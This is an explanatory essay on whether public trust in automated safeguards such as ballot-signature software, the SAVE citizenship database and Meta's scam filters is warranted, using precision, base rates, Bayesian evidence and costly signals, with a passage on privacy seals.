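# When public trust in visible automated safeguards is warranted

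## What it means for trust in a safeguard to be warranted

Governments, election offices and online platforms now use many automated systems to protect the public. Software compares the signatures on mail ballots with those on file, databases check whether registered voters are citizens, and machine-learning models take down scam accounts or label AI-generated images. Visible safeguards are those the public sees or hears about, and the organizations running them often present them as grounds for confidence. How much confidence a safeguard deserves depends on its effectiveness, meaning the harm it prevents compared with not having it, weighed against the harm its errors cause. For example, a signature check prevents harm by stopping forged ballots but causes harm when it rejects genuine ones.

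Before California's special election of November 2025, Riverside County's registrar of voters demonstrated a new signature tool, according to KESQ's *Registrar's office demonstrates new Auto Signature Verification tool ahead of special election*. Cameras in the office's sorting machines photograph each ballot, and software compares the signature with the voter's profile in seconds, which staff used to do by eye. Neighboring San Bernardino County sends any signature its software finds too dissimilar to trained staff, according to the county's *Can ASV software recognize differences in signatures*. In March 2026, Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced more advanced AI for finding scams and impersonation accounts. It wrote that early tests had caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found before, and had cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities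 by over 80%. On December 4, 2026, Meta (2026) reported removing over 1.8 million accounts suspected of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images) in three months.

A member of the public should now believe that the checks exist and catch something. But a Riverside voter cannot tell from a demonstration how many forged signatures get past the software, or how many genuine ones it flags. A Facebook user does not learn from a removal count how many sextortion accounts remain. Social Media Today reported Meta's estimate that fake accounts of all kinds make up about 4% of more than 3 billion monthly users, or over 120 million accounts. The count also leaves out mistaken removals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that the company's systems were deleting accounts in error and that people could often appeal only to more AI.

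### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone or something else will do. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or institution, and for a safeguard it depends mostly on effectiveness. Reliance is behavior, such as mailing the ballot or answering the stranger's message. The three often do not occur together. *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* (2026) cites a figure from earlier research that more than 80% of rejected ballot signatures are wrongly deemed invalid. A Washington State voter who has read this may distrust the signature check but still have to rely on it, because her state conducts its elections entirely by mail.

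People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their behavior suggests. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes people who report trusting an AI system but don't use it. It also describes a cross-cultural study whose participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgments about as much on the AI's advice. Usage figures are therefore poor evidence of trust, and worse evidence that the trust is deserved. According to *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, one has to compare behavior with evidence about the system itself.

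Some philosophers think a person can rely on software, as on a chair, but cannot trust it, because trust requires a partner capable of good will or of recognizing an obligation. Everett and colleagues allow that this may be correct, but add that people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon." The dispute matters little for safeguards, because officials or company staff with duties to the public are responsible for the software, and people can trust or distrust them in the full sense.

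The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that public debate dwells on who is trusted and neglects who deserves trust. In a 2007 poll, 90% of Britons trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. She observed that people can hold such attitudes without evidence, and that the attitudes don't help anyone judge a particular doctor. People trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and exposed their children to measles. Trust benefits the person who gives it only if it is well placed, while misplaced trust mainly benefits those "in the business of duping others". In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, she said the aim is to align trust with trustworthiness and mistrust with untrustworthiness.

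O'Neill also explained why trustworthiness is hard to judge. Untrustworthy people and institutions have to hide that they are untrustworthy, so they have the most reason to obscure the evidence that matters most. An election office that looks only for ways to raise confidence is therefore doing something a dishonest office could do just as well.

### Matching and tracking

Trust in a safeguard is warranted when it is in proportion to the safeguard's effectiveness and would fall if the safeguard got worse. Trust that rests on something unconnected to that effectiveness is unwarranted.

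The tracking condition draws on a computer science paper, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020), which defines trust in an AI model as warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Under the paper's test, trust is warranted if changing the model's ability to do its job would also change the user's trust. The paper gives the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Polished interfaces and good models often go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if the model's predictions got worse behind the same interface, this user would trust it just as much.

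Suppose two neighboring counties buy software to check ballot signatures. One county's software catches nearly all forgeries and rarely flags a genuine signature, while the other's is badly tuned, so it misses many forgeries and often flags genuine signatures. Both offices post the same short video, with a green tick and the words "AI-verified", and a resident of each county comes away with high trust. The resident with the good software has the right amount of trust, but only by luck, because the video would have persuaded her just as well if she lived in the other county. Her trust rests on a trust cue, a sign from which people infer that a system is trustworthy, and here the sign has no connection to how the software performs.

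Tracking is not sufficient either. A voter might lower her opinion of the software after every published error and still rate it far too highly, because she started out close to certain. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes a similar distinction from older research on automation, between calibration, where the level of trust fits the system, and resolution, where changes in trust follow changes in the system. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers disagree about what "appropriate trust" means and how to measure it.

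Taken literally, the tracking condition is also easy to meet, since nearly anyone's trust would fall if a safeguard failed badly enough to make the front page. A more useful question is how large a decline would have to be before people's trust responded. Jacovi and Miller suggest a way to measure this. An experimenter measures people's trust in a system, deliberately makes the system worse or better, and measures their trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

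No election office will sabotage its own software to run this experiment, but some have rules that can help show when the software is failing. In Washoe County, Nevada, a bipartisan team reviews a random sample of at least 1% of the signatures that the software has accepted. If the team rejects even one, the equipment fails the audit, and the county must take it out of use immediately and notify the Nevada Secretary of State. Suppose the software has accepted 100,000 signatures, the team reviews 1,000, and the reviewers never miss a bad one. If one accepted signature in a thousand is bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If one in ten thousand is bad, the chance is below 10%, so the audit will usually miss a slight decline, though it will catch a serious one.

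The audit also covers only part of the software's job. Jacovi and Miller argue that anyone who speaks of trusting a system should name what they trust it to do, which they call the contract. A signature check has at least two contracts: to stop forgeries and to let genuine ballots through. Washoe's reviewers sample accepted signatures, so the audit would not detect a sudden rise in genuine signatures that the software flags. A voter who relies on the audit has good grounds to believe that the software will not accept forgeries in large numbers, but the audit gives her no grounds to believe that the software will recognize her own handwriting. She need not follow the audit results herself, provided she has reason to think that the team would stop using a failing machine.

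### What the mismatches cost

Ballot counting by scanner is a fair example of an effective system that people also trust. In Georgia in 2020, a statewide hand recount and then a machine recount both reaffirmed the original presidential result, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *3rd Strike Against Voter Fraud Claims Means They're Out*. States United's *Sharing the Facts About Americans' Trust in How They Vote* describes polling in which Americans report high trust in counting by scan, with or without additional verification. Trust and effectiveness match reasonably well here, but a poll of this kind cannot show whether trust would fall if the scanners got worse.

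Signature checking in the same Georgia election drew far more suspicion. President Trump blamed his loss on officials' failure to match signatures. State investigators then examined 15,118 of the envelopes that Cobb County had accepted, about a tenth of all its absentee ballots, and found no fraudulent ballots. Staff should have sent two envelopes back for correction, but the right voter had filled out each ballot. The audit covered only accepted envelopes, so it could not detect genuine ballots that the county had wrongly rejected. One would also expect to find no fraud if hardly anyone had attempted it. Still, the audit was strong evidence against the charge that officials had let forged ballots through in Cobb. It did not settle the matter, and as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted at the time, it could restore confidence only if the public trusted its results.

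False claims caused this undertrust, which has had serious consequences and helped the claims persist. In 2021 the Georgia legislature, citing voters' concerns about fraud, replaced signature matching with driver's license numbers and other identification, ProPublica reported. In January 2026 the FBI seized more than 650 boxes of ballots and other materials from Fulton County, which had counted its 2020 ballots three times. WYSU's *The FBI seizure of Georgia 2020 election ballots relies on debunked claims* (2026) reports that the affidavit behind the search relied on claims that had already been disproved. The FBI then ordered 260 analysts to work on the case.

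The harm from overtrust is harder to notice. In the 1980s, as Mehrotra and colleagues recount, researchers found that people using computer decision aids followed the advice even when other available information clearly showed it was wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Members of the public can make a similar mistake without using the software themselves. A teenager who has heard about 1.8 million removals may assume a new follower is safe because Meta would surely have caught a blackmailer. If enough people drop their guard in this way, a weak safeguard can leave them worse off than having none. Security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer, carries this risk.

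Lawmakers can also trust a safeguard too much. After 2020, conservative legislators in many states pushed strict signature-matching laws as a defense against fraud. A political scientist who testified against Ohio's law in a contested lawsuit estimated that it blocked 32 legitimate ballots for every illegitimate one. If this one expert witness's estimate is anywhere near right, supporters of these laws ignored the voters shut out and put too much trust in the same kind of check that Georgians distrusted too much because they believed it let forgeries in.

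Distrust of a poor safeguard is desirable, and Jacovi and Miller call it warranted when the system's failings cause it. Distrust of the FBI's possible use of AI to judge the Fulton County envelopes is probably warranted in this sense. Specialists consulted by ProPublica doubted that general-purpose AI could do the work accurately, and they pointed out that comparing each envelope with a single registration signature would produce many false discrepancies. Better software and more signatures per voter would reduce their doubt. Those improvements would not reassure someone who objects only to the administration ordering the review, so that person's distrust is not warranted in this sense, even if the objection is sound on other grounds.

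### Trust in the tool, the institution and the outcome

A person can trust signature-verification software, distrust the county that runs it, and distrust the national result even more. Liao and Sundar separate trust in a model from trust in the company behind it and from trust in AI as a technology, and election research needs similar distinctions. *Signed, Sealed, Counted?*, a survey experiment on signature verification by algorithm, concerns confidence in the tool, while post-election polls usually measure confidence in the outcome. In a survey of 11,406 eligible voters reported by Times of San Diego, confidence in national vote counts was 70% just before the 2024 presidential election, 77% in the days after it and 60% about a year later. Some of the rise may have been a fair response to an election that ran smoothly. But vote-counting equipment does not improve in a week and then worsen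 over a year, so movements this large must mostly reflect something else. Over the same general period, most Americans still expressed a great deal or a fair amount of trust in voting by mail, according to States United.

Confidence often comes mainly from trust in the institution. Change Research (2026) asked voters whose confidence had held steady or risen to explain why. The most common reason, cited by 48%, was knowing what to expect from the process; 39% cited trust in how their state runs elections, and 28% cited trust in their local officials. Only about one in five mentioned efforts to make elections more secure. Some of this trust may come from procedural legitimacy, people's acceptance of an authority's decisions because its way of making them seems fair.

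A result for one of these objects does not carry over to the others. During the 2024 campaign, researchers sent conservative voters in Texas messages designed to raise trust in elections. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reported that the voters' general confidence in elections did not rise and that they did not revise their beliefs about how often noncitizens vote illegally. Their trust in the vote-by-mail process may have gone up a little, so an office that had asked only about mail voting might have considered the messages a modest success.

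## How to measure what an automated safeguard does

Comparing trust in an automated safeguard with its effectiveness requires more than the count of flags or accuracy percentage that officials usually announce. Any such safeguard, like signature software, can flag innocent cases or miss real violations, and you need five rates to describe how well it works.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are violations. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the tool flags, and specificity is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly.

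A voter who gets a letter questioning her eligibility should care most about precision, because it is the chance that such a letter is justified. It follows from the first three rates. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. Out of all cases, the tool rightly flags a share b × s and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × (1 − c). Precision is the right flags divided by all flags:

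precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × (1 − c))

Accuracy is the right flags plus the innocent cases left alone, or b × s + (1 − b) × c.

Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered voters, of whom 100 are ineligible. Its tool flags 95% of the ineligible voters and 0.01% of the eligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 100 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 999,800 | 999,805 |
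| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The tool makes 105 mistakes in a million, so it is 99.99% accurate, but about half its flags are wrong, since only 95 of the 195 people it flags are ineligible. The accuracy figure is high anyway because nearly everyone on the roll is eligible, and each eligible person the tool doesn't flag counts as a correct decision. A program that never flagged anybody would make 100 mistakes and be slightly more accurate.

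Precision also depends on the base rate, even if the tool stays the same. With 1,000 ineligible voters on the same roll, this tool would be right on about 90% of its flags; with 10, it would be right on fewer than 9%. Real base rates for noncitizen registration are low. Votebeat (2025) reported that a 2024 review in Iowa identified 277 registered noncitizens among nearly 2.3 million voters, and that a Georgia audit the same year found 20 among more than 8 million. At those rates, the imaginary tool would be right on about half its flags in Iowa and about 2% in Georgia. Officials can only count the noncitizens they find, so the true base rates may be higher.

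Whether 49% precision is good depends on what the office does with a flag. It is excellent for choosing which files to check. An official who pulled 195 files at random would almost certainly find no ineligible voter, while one who pulled the 195 flagged files would find 95. If the office instead cancels all 195 registrations without checking them, it removes 100 eligible voters along with the 95 ineligible ones.

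### How SAVE checks citizenship

The best-documented recent case is Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The government created it about 40 years ago to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) explains that SAVE queries other federal databases rather than holding a list of citizens, and that its answers can be wrong when the records in those databases are wrong or out of date.

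SAVE used to be of little use to election offices because they needed a voter's DHS immigration number, which registration forms do not ask for, and had to pay for searches one at a time. Fewer than a dozen states had agreements to check voters this way before 2025, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System*. In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data, and USCIS had 30 days to rebuild the system. It added Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload entire voter rolls and search by full or partial Social Security number.

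On May 22, 2025, USCIS announced what it called "a single, reliable source" for verifying immigration status and citizenship (Institute for Responsive Government, *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship*, 2025). The next month David Jennings, a USCIS deputy, told activists that his team had tested and deployed the new version of SAVE in two weeks. But Leland Dudek, acting head of the Social Security Administration until that May, told ProPublica that DHS staff would probably make "some massive mistakes" in matching the files. In November the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank, called using SAVE in elections promising but "nascent and untested".

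According to emails obtained by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, SAVE first checks the Social Security Administration's citizenship information and apparently stops there if the voter is listed as a citizen. Otherwise, DHS searches other databases, where staff can have trouble finding and matching all of the government's records on one person. In late 2025 DHS also gained access to passport data, which is more current for some people born abroad. If a person who claims citizenship still comes up as a possible noncitizen, USCIS staff check the case by hand, according to The Washington Times (2026). The state then gets the answer and decides what to do.

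This sequence of searches is most likely to misclassify naturalized citizens. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and their Social Security record may never be updated. The later searches should correct this, since DHS holds some of the most accurate citizenship records. But a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those records without the voter's DHS identifier, which staff cannot always find. DHS could therefore have proof that a voter is a citizen and still report her to her state as a possible noncitizen.

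The Washington Times describes two other common errors. Some people were citizens from birth but were born abroad and never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent, but no one updated their files.

These mistakes fall on a small part of the electorate, so a single specificity figure for the whole roll is misleading. Suppose 50,000 of the million voters in the example are naturalized citizens, and all 100 wrong flags fall on them. The rate of wrong flags is then 0.01% for voters as a whole but 0.2% for naturalized citizens, twenty times as high.

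### What the results show, place by place

By early 2026, at least seven states, with about 35 million registered voters in total, had published results. SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 people, or about 0.01%. The table compares this rate with the figures for particular places. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected most of the county figures, and *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reported the final Texas count.

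| Where | Voters searched | Flagged | Flagged people later found to be citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | about 35 million | about 4,200 | no combined figure |
| Texas | more than 18 million | 2,724 | 578 (21%) |
| Denton County, Texas | whole roll | 84 | at least 12 (14%) |
| Boone County, Missouri | preselected voters only | 74 | more than half; the list fell to 33 |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | preselected voters only | 691 | the list fell to 133, a drop of 81% |
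| Four jurisdictions, December 2026 study | not given here | not given here | 22%, "likely higher" |

The share of wrong flags ranges from 14% to 81%, partly because officials counted at different times. Early on, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 Texas counties with flagged voters and got usable data from 97. Just over 5% of the people flagged there had proved to be citizens. By September 2026 the state's figure was 21%. It rose because officials had looked harder and better data had arrived, not because SAVE had become less accurate. According to the Texas Secretary of State's release, quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026), 506 of the 578 corrections were due to passport information that DHS added after the state's first run. A later run of the same roll would therefore have avoided most of the errors that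 Texas has confirmed.

Texas referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to its attorney general. Besides those cases and the 578 citizens, about 2,000 people were flagged. Some are presumably noncitizens who registered and never voted, and some are probably citizens who did not answer a letter. Precision in Texas could therefore be as high as 79%, if all of the 2,000 are noncitizens, or as low as 4%, if only the referred cases are.

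Denton County had the same problem on a smaller scale. Staff got a clear answer on 26 of their 84 flagged voters. Of those 26, 12 were citizens and 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. The 14% in the table is right only if all 58 unresolved voters are noncitizens. If all 58 were citizens, the share of wrong flags would be 83%. The county's elections administrator, Frank Phillips, followed the state's instructions and removed the people who did not reply by the deadline, but said his gut feeling was that more of those on the list were citizens than not.

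Failing to answer a letter that asks for proof of citizenship is weak evidence that a voter is ineligible. An official in Cameron County, on the Mexican border, told The Texas Tribune about a voter who was a citizen but hesitated to bring papers to a county building for fear of meeting federal officers there. The letters gave people 30 days to respond. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that one went to a man born in South Africa who had become a citizen as a teenager, more than a decade earlier.

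In Travis County, the estimate depended on who checked and which files they used. The state found in December 2025 that 11 of the county's 97 flagged voters had shown proof of citizenship when they applied for a driver's license or state ID. The Washington Times reported in May 2026 that the county put the number at 65.

Missouri's figures differ for another reason. The state searched only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had some reason to suspect, rather than its whole roll. Most of the flags in Boone and St. Louis counties were wrong, even though the formula above implies that a higher base rate should have made them more reliable. The most likely explanation is that whatever made these voters look suspicious, such as an old record of noncitizen status, is also common among naturalized citizens. Choosing them raised the base rate but lowered the specificity, because the search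 included a larger share of the people SAVE misreads. Missouri also received its first results in October 2025, before the passport data arrived.

Flag counts are also hard to compare across states. The Center for Election Innovation & Research, a nonprofit that advises election officials, found no "apples to apples" comparisons because states use different methods and standards of evidence, and some announce the results of cursory reviews while others wait. NPR reported the federal government's total as 28,635 flags among more than 65 million voters in 26 states, or 0.04%. That is over three times the share in the seven states that had published earlier.

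### The December 2026 examination

On December 7, 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center published a study of SAVE, with Jack Friedman as lead author. The researchers had detailed enough data from four jurisdictions to see what became of the people SAVE had flagged, and 22% of those people turned out to be citizens. Stella reports in *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* that the center considers the true share "likely higher" and found that SAVE had flagged only 0.018% of the voters it checked. The study measures precision directly, which few official announcements do. But it counts only confirmed mistakes, and the four jurisdictions may not represent the other places that use SAVE.

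Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, wrote that SAVE had misidentified "at least one in five American voters" as noncitizens, but that figure applies only to the voters SAVE flagged. If the 22% error rate held for everyone SAVE flagged, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 0.004% of the voters it checked, or one in 25,000, which is lower than the imaginary tool's one in 10,000. SAVE is therefore right about almost everyone it checks but wrong about at least a fifth of the people it flags, and the public needs both figures to judge it.

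From these two figures, the center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the only test of whether someone is a citizen but is useful as a first screen. Friedman said that SAVE can confirm the citizenship of most voters and that officials must vet its noncitizen results with additional information.

### What the official accuracy rate measures

USCIS gives Congress an accuracy rate for SAVE that sounds far better than 78%. The Washington Times reported that it was 99% in 2024 and 98% in 2025, and that the agency had lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, which wants more citizenship checks, told the paper she was "pretty happy with that for a government program".

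The figure is the share of manually reviewed cases in which a USCIS employee verified the record correctly. It does not cover the voters whom SAVE cleared automatically, and it is not the share of flags that turned out to be right. It also can't be read as an error rate for all voters, because 2% of the about 60 million names that states ran would be 1.2 million wrong answers, and SAVE had flagged only a little over 25,000 people in total by March 2026. The rate may also include reviews for benefit programs, which SAVE still serves.

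The 98% and the 22% can therefore both be correct. A reviewer may properly handle the records she has but be missing the crucial one, a naturalization certificate filed under a number she does not have. An agency can also keep the rate high while flags remain unreliable in a state that checked its roll before the data improved. An accuracy percentage means little unless the agency also says which cases it counted.

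Comparisons between systems need the same care. The government reports that E-Verify, its system for checking new employees, wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 of the people it checks. SAVE's confirmed rate, also measured against everyone checked, is much lower at one in 25,000. But the two systems check different populations, and SAVE's rate leaves out wrongly flagged citizens whom nobody has yet identified.

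### The case for SAVE, and the ruling that allows it

Officials mostly defend SAVE by pointing to what happens after a flag. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that oversees SAVE, said his agency supplies a tool and states must decide whom to keep on their voter rolls when it cannot verify citizenship. A spokesperson for the Texas Secretary of State called SAVE "the preeminent data source on citizenship" and said the office applied its normal checks and balances. Denny Hoskins, Missouri's secretary of state, said no system is 100% accurate. USCIS says its work will help restore trust in elections.

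If states treat flags as leads, the defense is good, and on the example's numbers a screen like this saves a lot of work. But some states did not treat them that way. Texas sent counties its list without first comparing it with the state's own driver's license records, which would have cleared some voters at once. Missouri told clerks to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while it checked. When reporters asked about this, Hoskins said it was a "good point". Whether review by officials corrects wrong flags is a separate question from how accurate the flags are.

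Texas later partly corrected itself. In April 2026 its secretary of state, Jane Nelson, wrote to federal officials to ensure that they were using the most accurate data (Contreras, 2026, *Texas election chief questioned federal citizen roll tool*). In July her office told counties to immediately reinstate anyone they had removed who had already shown the state proof of citizenship (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*).

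SAVE did find people who should not have been on the rolls, including Denton County's 14, whom election workers had registered by mistake. Other Texans told clerks that they had misunderstood the questions when getting a driver's license. In Florida, Alachua County, which has about 162,600 registered voters, removed nine people using information from SAVE, according to PolitiFact. The state would not say how many citizens the tool had wrongly flagged there. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counts 125 suspected or established cases of noncitizen voting among more than 20 million registered voters, combining the 117 Texas referrals with cases from Maricopa County, Arizona. On the day Texas announced its referrals, state and federal officials charged seven people in Tarrant County with crimes connected to noncitizen voting.

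These results do not support a much larger claim that DHS made in July 2026, when it announced that it had found 250,000 noncitizens on the voter rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The number did not come from those states running their rolls through SAVE, and OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) noted that DHS had not disclosed how it got it. A month later, Joffe-Block and Parks (2026) reported in *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* that the department's messages to the states described the data as preliminary. In September, according to Rivas in *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada*, Nevada officials said that 185 voters whom DHS had identified as noncitizens were all citizens, which would make the precision of that batch zero.

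Courts have considered SAVE mainly on other grounds. In June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked the expanded version, finding that pooling and disclosing personal data violated privacy and administrative law. In September the Supreme Court allowed its use for now, with the three liberal justices dissenting. The majority reasoned that the block kept the government from helping states with individual inquiries. Federal law permits those inquiries even in the 90 days before an election, when states may not "systematically" remove voters. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalized citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

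Neither side tried to measure SAVE's precision, so the order is not evidence that SAVE works well. Election experts quoted in News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) said the order also came too late to matter much in the midterms. The government had told the Court that the block undermined public confidence in the elections, while Singh (2026) argues in *Watch Out for False Voter Fraud Claims Fueled by SAVE Program* that misuse of the tool erodes that confidence. Both claims are about how people react, so SAVE's error rates cannot show whether either is true.

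### What a count of flags cannot show

Even a state that investigated every flag and published the outcomes would know only SAVE's precision, not its sensitivity, because missed cases are never flagged. In the December study, if 0.018% of voters were flagged and at most 78% of those were noncitizens, SAVE caught at most about 0.014% of the roll. That share is the base rate multiplied by the sensitivity, and neither can be worked out from the flags alone. If SAVE catches 95% of noncitizens, at most about one registered voter in 6,800 is a noncitizen. If it catches half, at most about one in 3,600 is.

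Checking a sample of unflagged voters would rarely help. In the example, 5 of the 999,805 voters the tool cleared are ineligible, so an investigator would have to check about 200,000 to expect to find one. A better test starts with violations found another way. The Brennan Center notes that election officials also cross-check their rolls against jury lists, on which people have stated whether they are citizens. If jury lists led to 40 confirmed noncitizens in a state and SAVE had flagged 30 of them, its sensitivity would be about 75%, provided that SAVE catches noncitizens who disclose their status on a jury form as often as those who do not.

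The order of SAVE's searches gives some reason to doubt that it catches every noncitizen. If a Social Security record wrongly lists someone as a citizen and the search ends there, no later database can correct the error. Passport data, which DHS checks later, can remove wrong flags but probably cannot add missing ones. An agency can therefore make a tool fairer to citizens, and lower its flag count, without making it any better at finding noncitizens.

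A correct flag also doesn't always mean that the safeguard prevented harm. In Iowa, 35 of the 277 registered noncitizens had voted in 2024, and in Georgia, nine of the 20 had ever voted. Removing the others may or may not have prevented future illegal votes. Other protections were already in place. A noncitizen who tries to register commits a crime punishable by jail or fines (Brookings) and risks deportation (Brennan Center). In July 2026 DHS claimed that Georgia had about 2,500 noncitizen voters, but Groves (2026) reported in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had only applied to register and were still "pending". The state had never put them on the rolls, so flagging them again prevented no votes.

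The count of correct flags can also understate a safeguard's benefit. If news of the checks discouraged noncitizens from registering, there would be fewer people to flag, and a check that deterred all of them would produce no correct flags. Estimating the harm prevented requires a comparison, such as between similar counties that adopted the check at different times, with violations in each county counted independently of the check.

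The comparison has to run for some time, because people who want to get past a check can learn how it works. This probably matters little for SAVE, since many of the ineligible registrants Texas clerks described were not trying to deceive anyone, and some had openly marked themselves as noncitizens. It matters much more for a platform's scam filter. Suppose a filter catches 90% of scam accounts in its first month, and scammers then change their wording and photographs until it catches 40%. If they also open more accounts, removals can rise while more scams reach users. The sensitivity measured before launch would no longer be accurate, and the company would have to test the filter again on new scams found by other means.

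## What an announcement proves, and what security theater is

The public seldom learns a safeguard's precision or sensitivity. People often cannot verify an AI system's quality before or even after using it, according to *Understanding How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes* (2026). Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) add in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI developers have a motive to overstate their systems' performance and often cite trade secrets, privacy or security when they limit outsiders' access. Most people get an announcement instead, which is evidence, and one can work out how strong it is.

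### How far an announcement should move belief

Suppose a resident hears that her county has installed new signature software, and she wants to know whether it works. She should ask how likely she was to hear this if the software works, and how likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule turns the two answers into a new belief:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the announcement if the software works ÷ chance of the announcement if it does not)

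Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Say the resident is undecided, so her odds that the software works are 1 to 1. Say also that an office whose software works would hold a press demonstration 90% of the time. An office whose software doesn't work would hold one 80% of the time, because it has paid for the product and its staff probably believe in it. The ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, so a demonstration should raise her belief that the software works from 50% to 53%.

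Now suppose the office does something that 60% of offices with working software would do, compared with 10% of other offices. The ratio is 6, so her belief should rise to 86%. This is far better evidence, although fewer of the offices with working software provide it.

An office's silence is also evidence. If 90% of good offices and 80% of bad ones hold demonstrations, then 10% of good offices and 20% of bad ones don't. A resident who thought her county's office was 50% likely to be good should lower that to 33% if it stays quiet. When nearly every office makes an announcement, an announcement is weaker evidence than silence.

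When USCIS announced the rebuilt SAVE system in May 2025, it called the system reliable, but the announcement was weak evidence of that. The agency was working to a presidential order and a deadline, so it would have announced a new system whether or not the system matched records well. The announcement proved that the system existed and that states could use it, but was little help in predicting how many citizens it would flag.

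Ten press releases from one office add little more evidence than one, since an office that would issue the first would usually issue the other nine. By contrast, ten independent announcements, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together raise a 50% belief to 76%. The starting belief also matters. A voter who gives the software only a 10% chance of working should move to 40% after the strong signal, so she may still doubt it without having ignored the evidence.

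### Cheap and costly signals

Economists call a signal cheap if a bad operator can send it about as easily as a good one. A signal is costly in the useful sense if it costs a bad operator more. A polished video may cost an election office $50,000, but it isn't costly in this sense because the price is the same whether or not the software works.

A guarantee can be better evidence than an announcement because it costs a company more when its safeguard works badly. Suppose a platform promises $500 to every user whom a scammer defrauds through an account that its filter had cleared. If the filter leaves 100 victims a year, the promise costs $50,000. If it leaves 10,000, the promise costs $5 million, and a company that knows its filter is bad will probably not make it. Publishing an error rate that outsiders can recompute has a similar effect, as does a public audit that the safeguard could fail.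 Laws against deceptive claims can also make a false announcement expensive, if someone enforces them.

Good operators can't always send costly signals. A small county with excellent software may have no money for a guarantee and no statistician to publish error rates. In the strong-signal example, 40% of good offices do not send the signal, so a resident who doesn't see it should lower her belief that the office is good to 31%, not to zero.

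### Privacy seals

A certificate is supposed to solve this problem by having someone else check, but whether it does depends on who applies and who passes. In adverse selection, the people or firms most eager to enter an arrangement are the ones the other side least wants, as when bad drivers buy the most car insurance.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this among websites carrying the privacy seal of TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. He starts from the rule above, that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. To tell the two apart, he used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and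 scanned for spyware. His sample was about half a million of the most visited sites.

| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

By these counts, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.45, so the seal was evidence against a site. A visitor who could put the odds that a site was trustworthy at 39 to 1 before noticing the seal should have lowered them to about 17 to 1 afterwards. Most sealed sites were still trustworthy, but the seal, which was meant to reassure visitors, should have made them slightly more careful.

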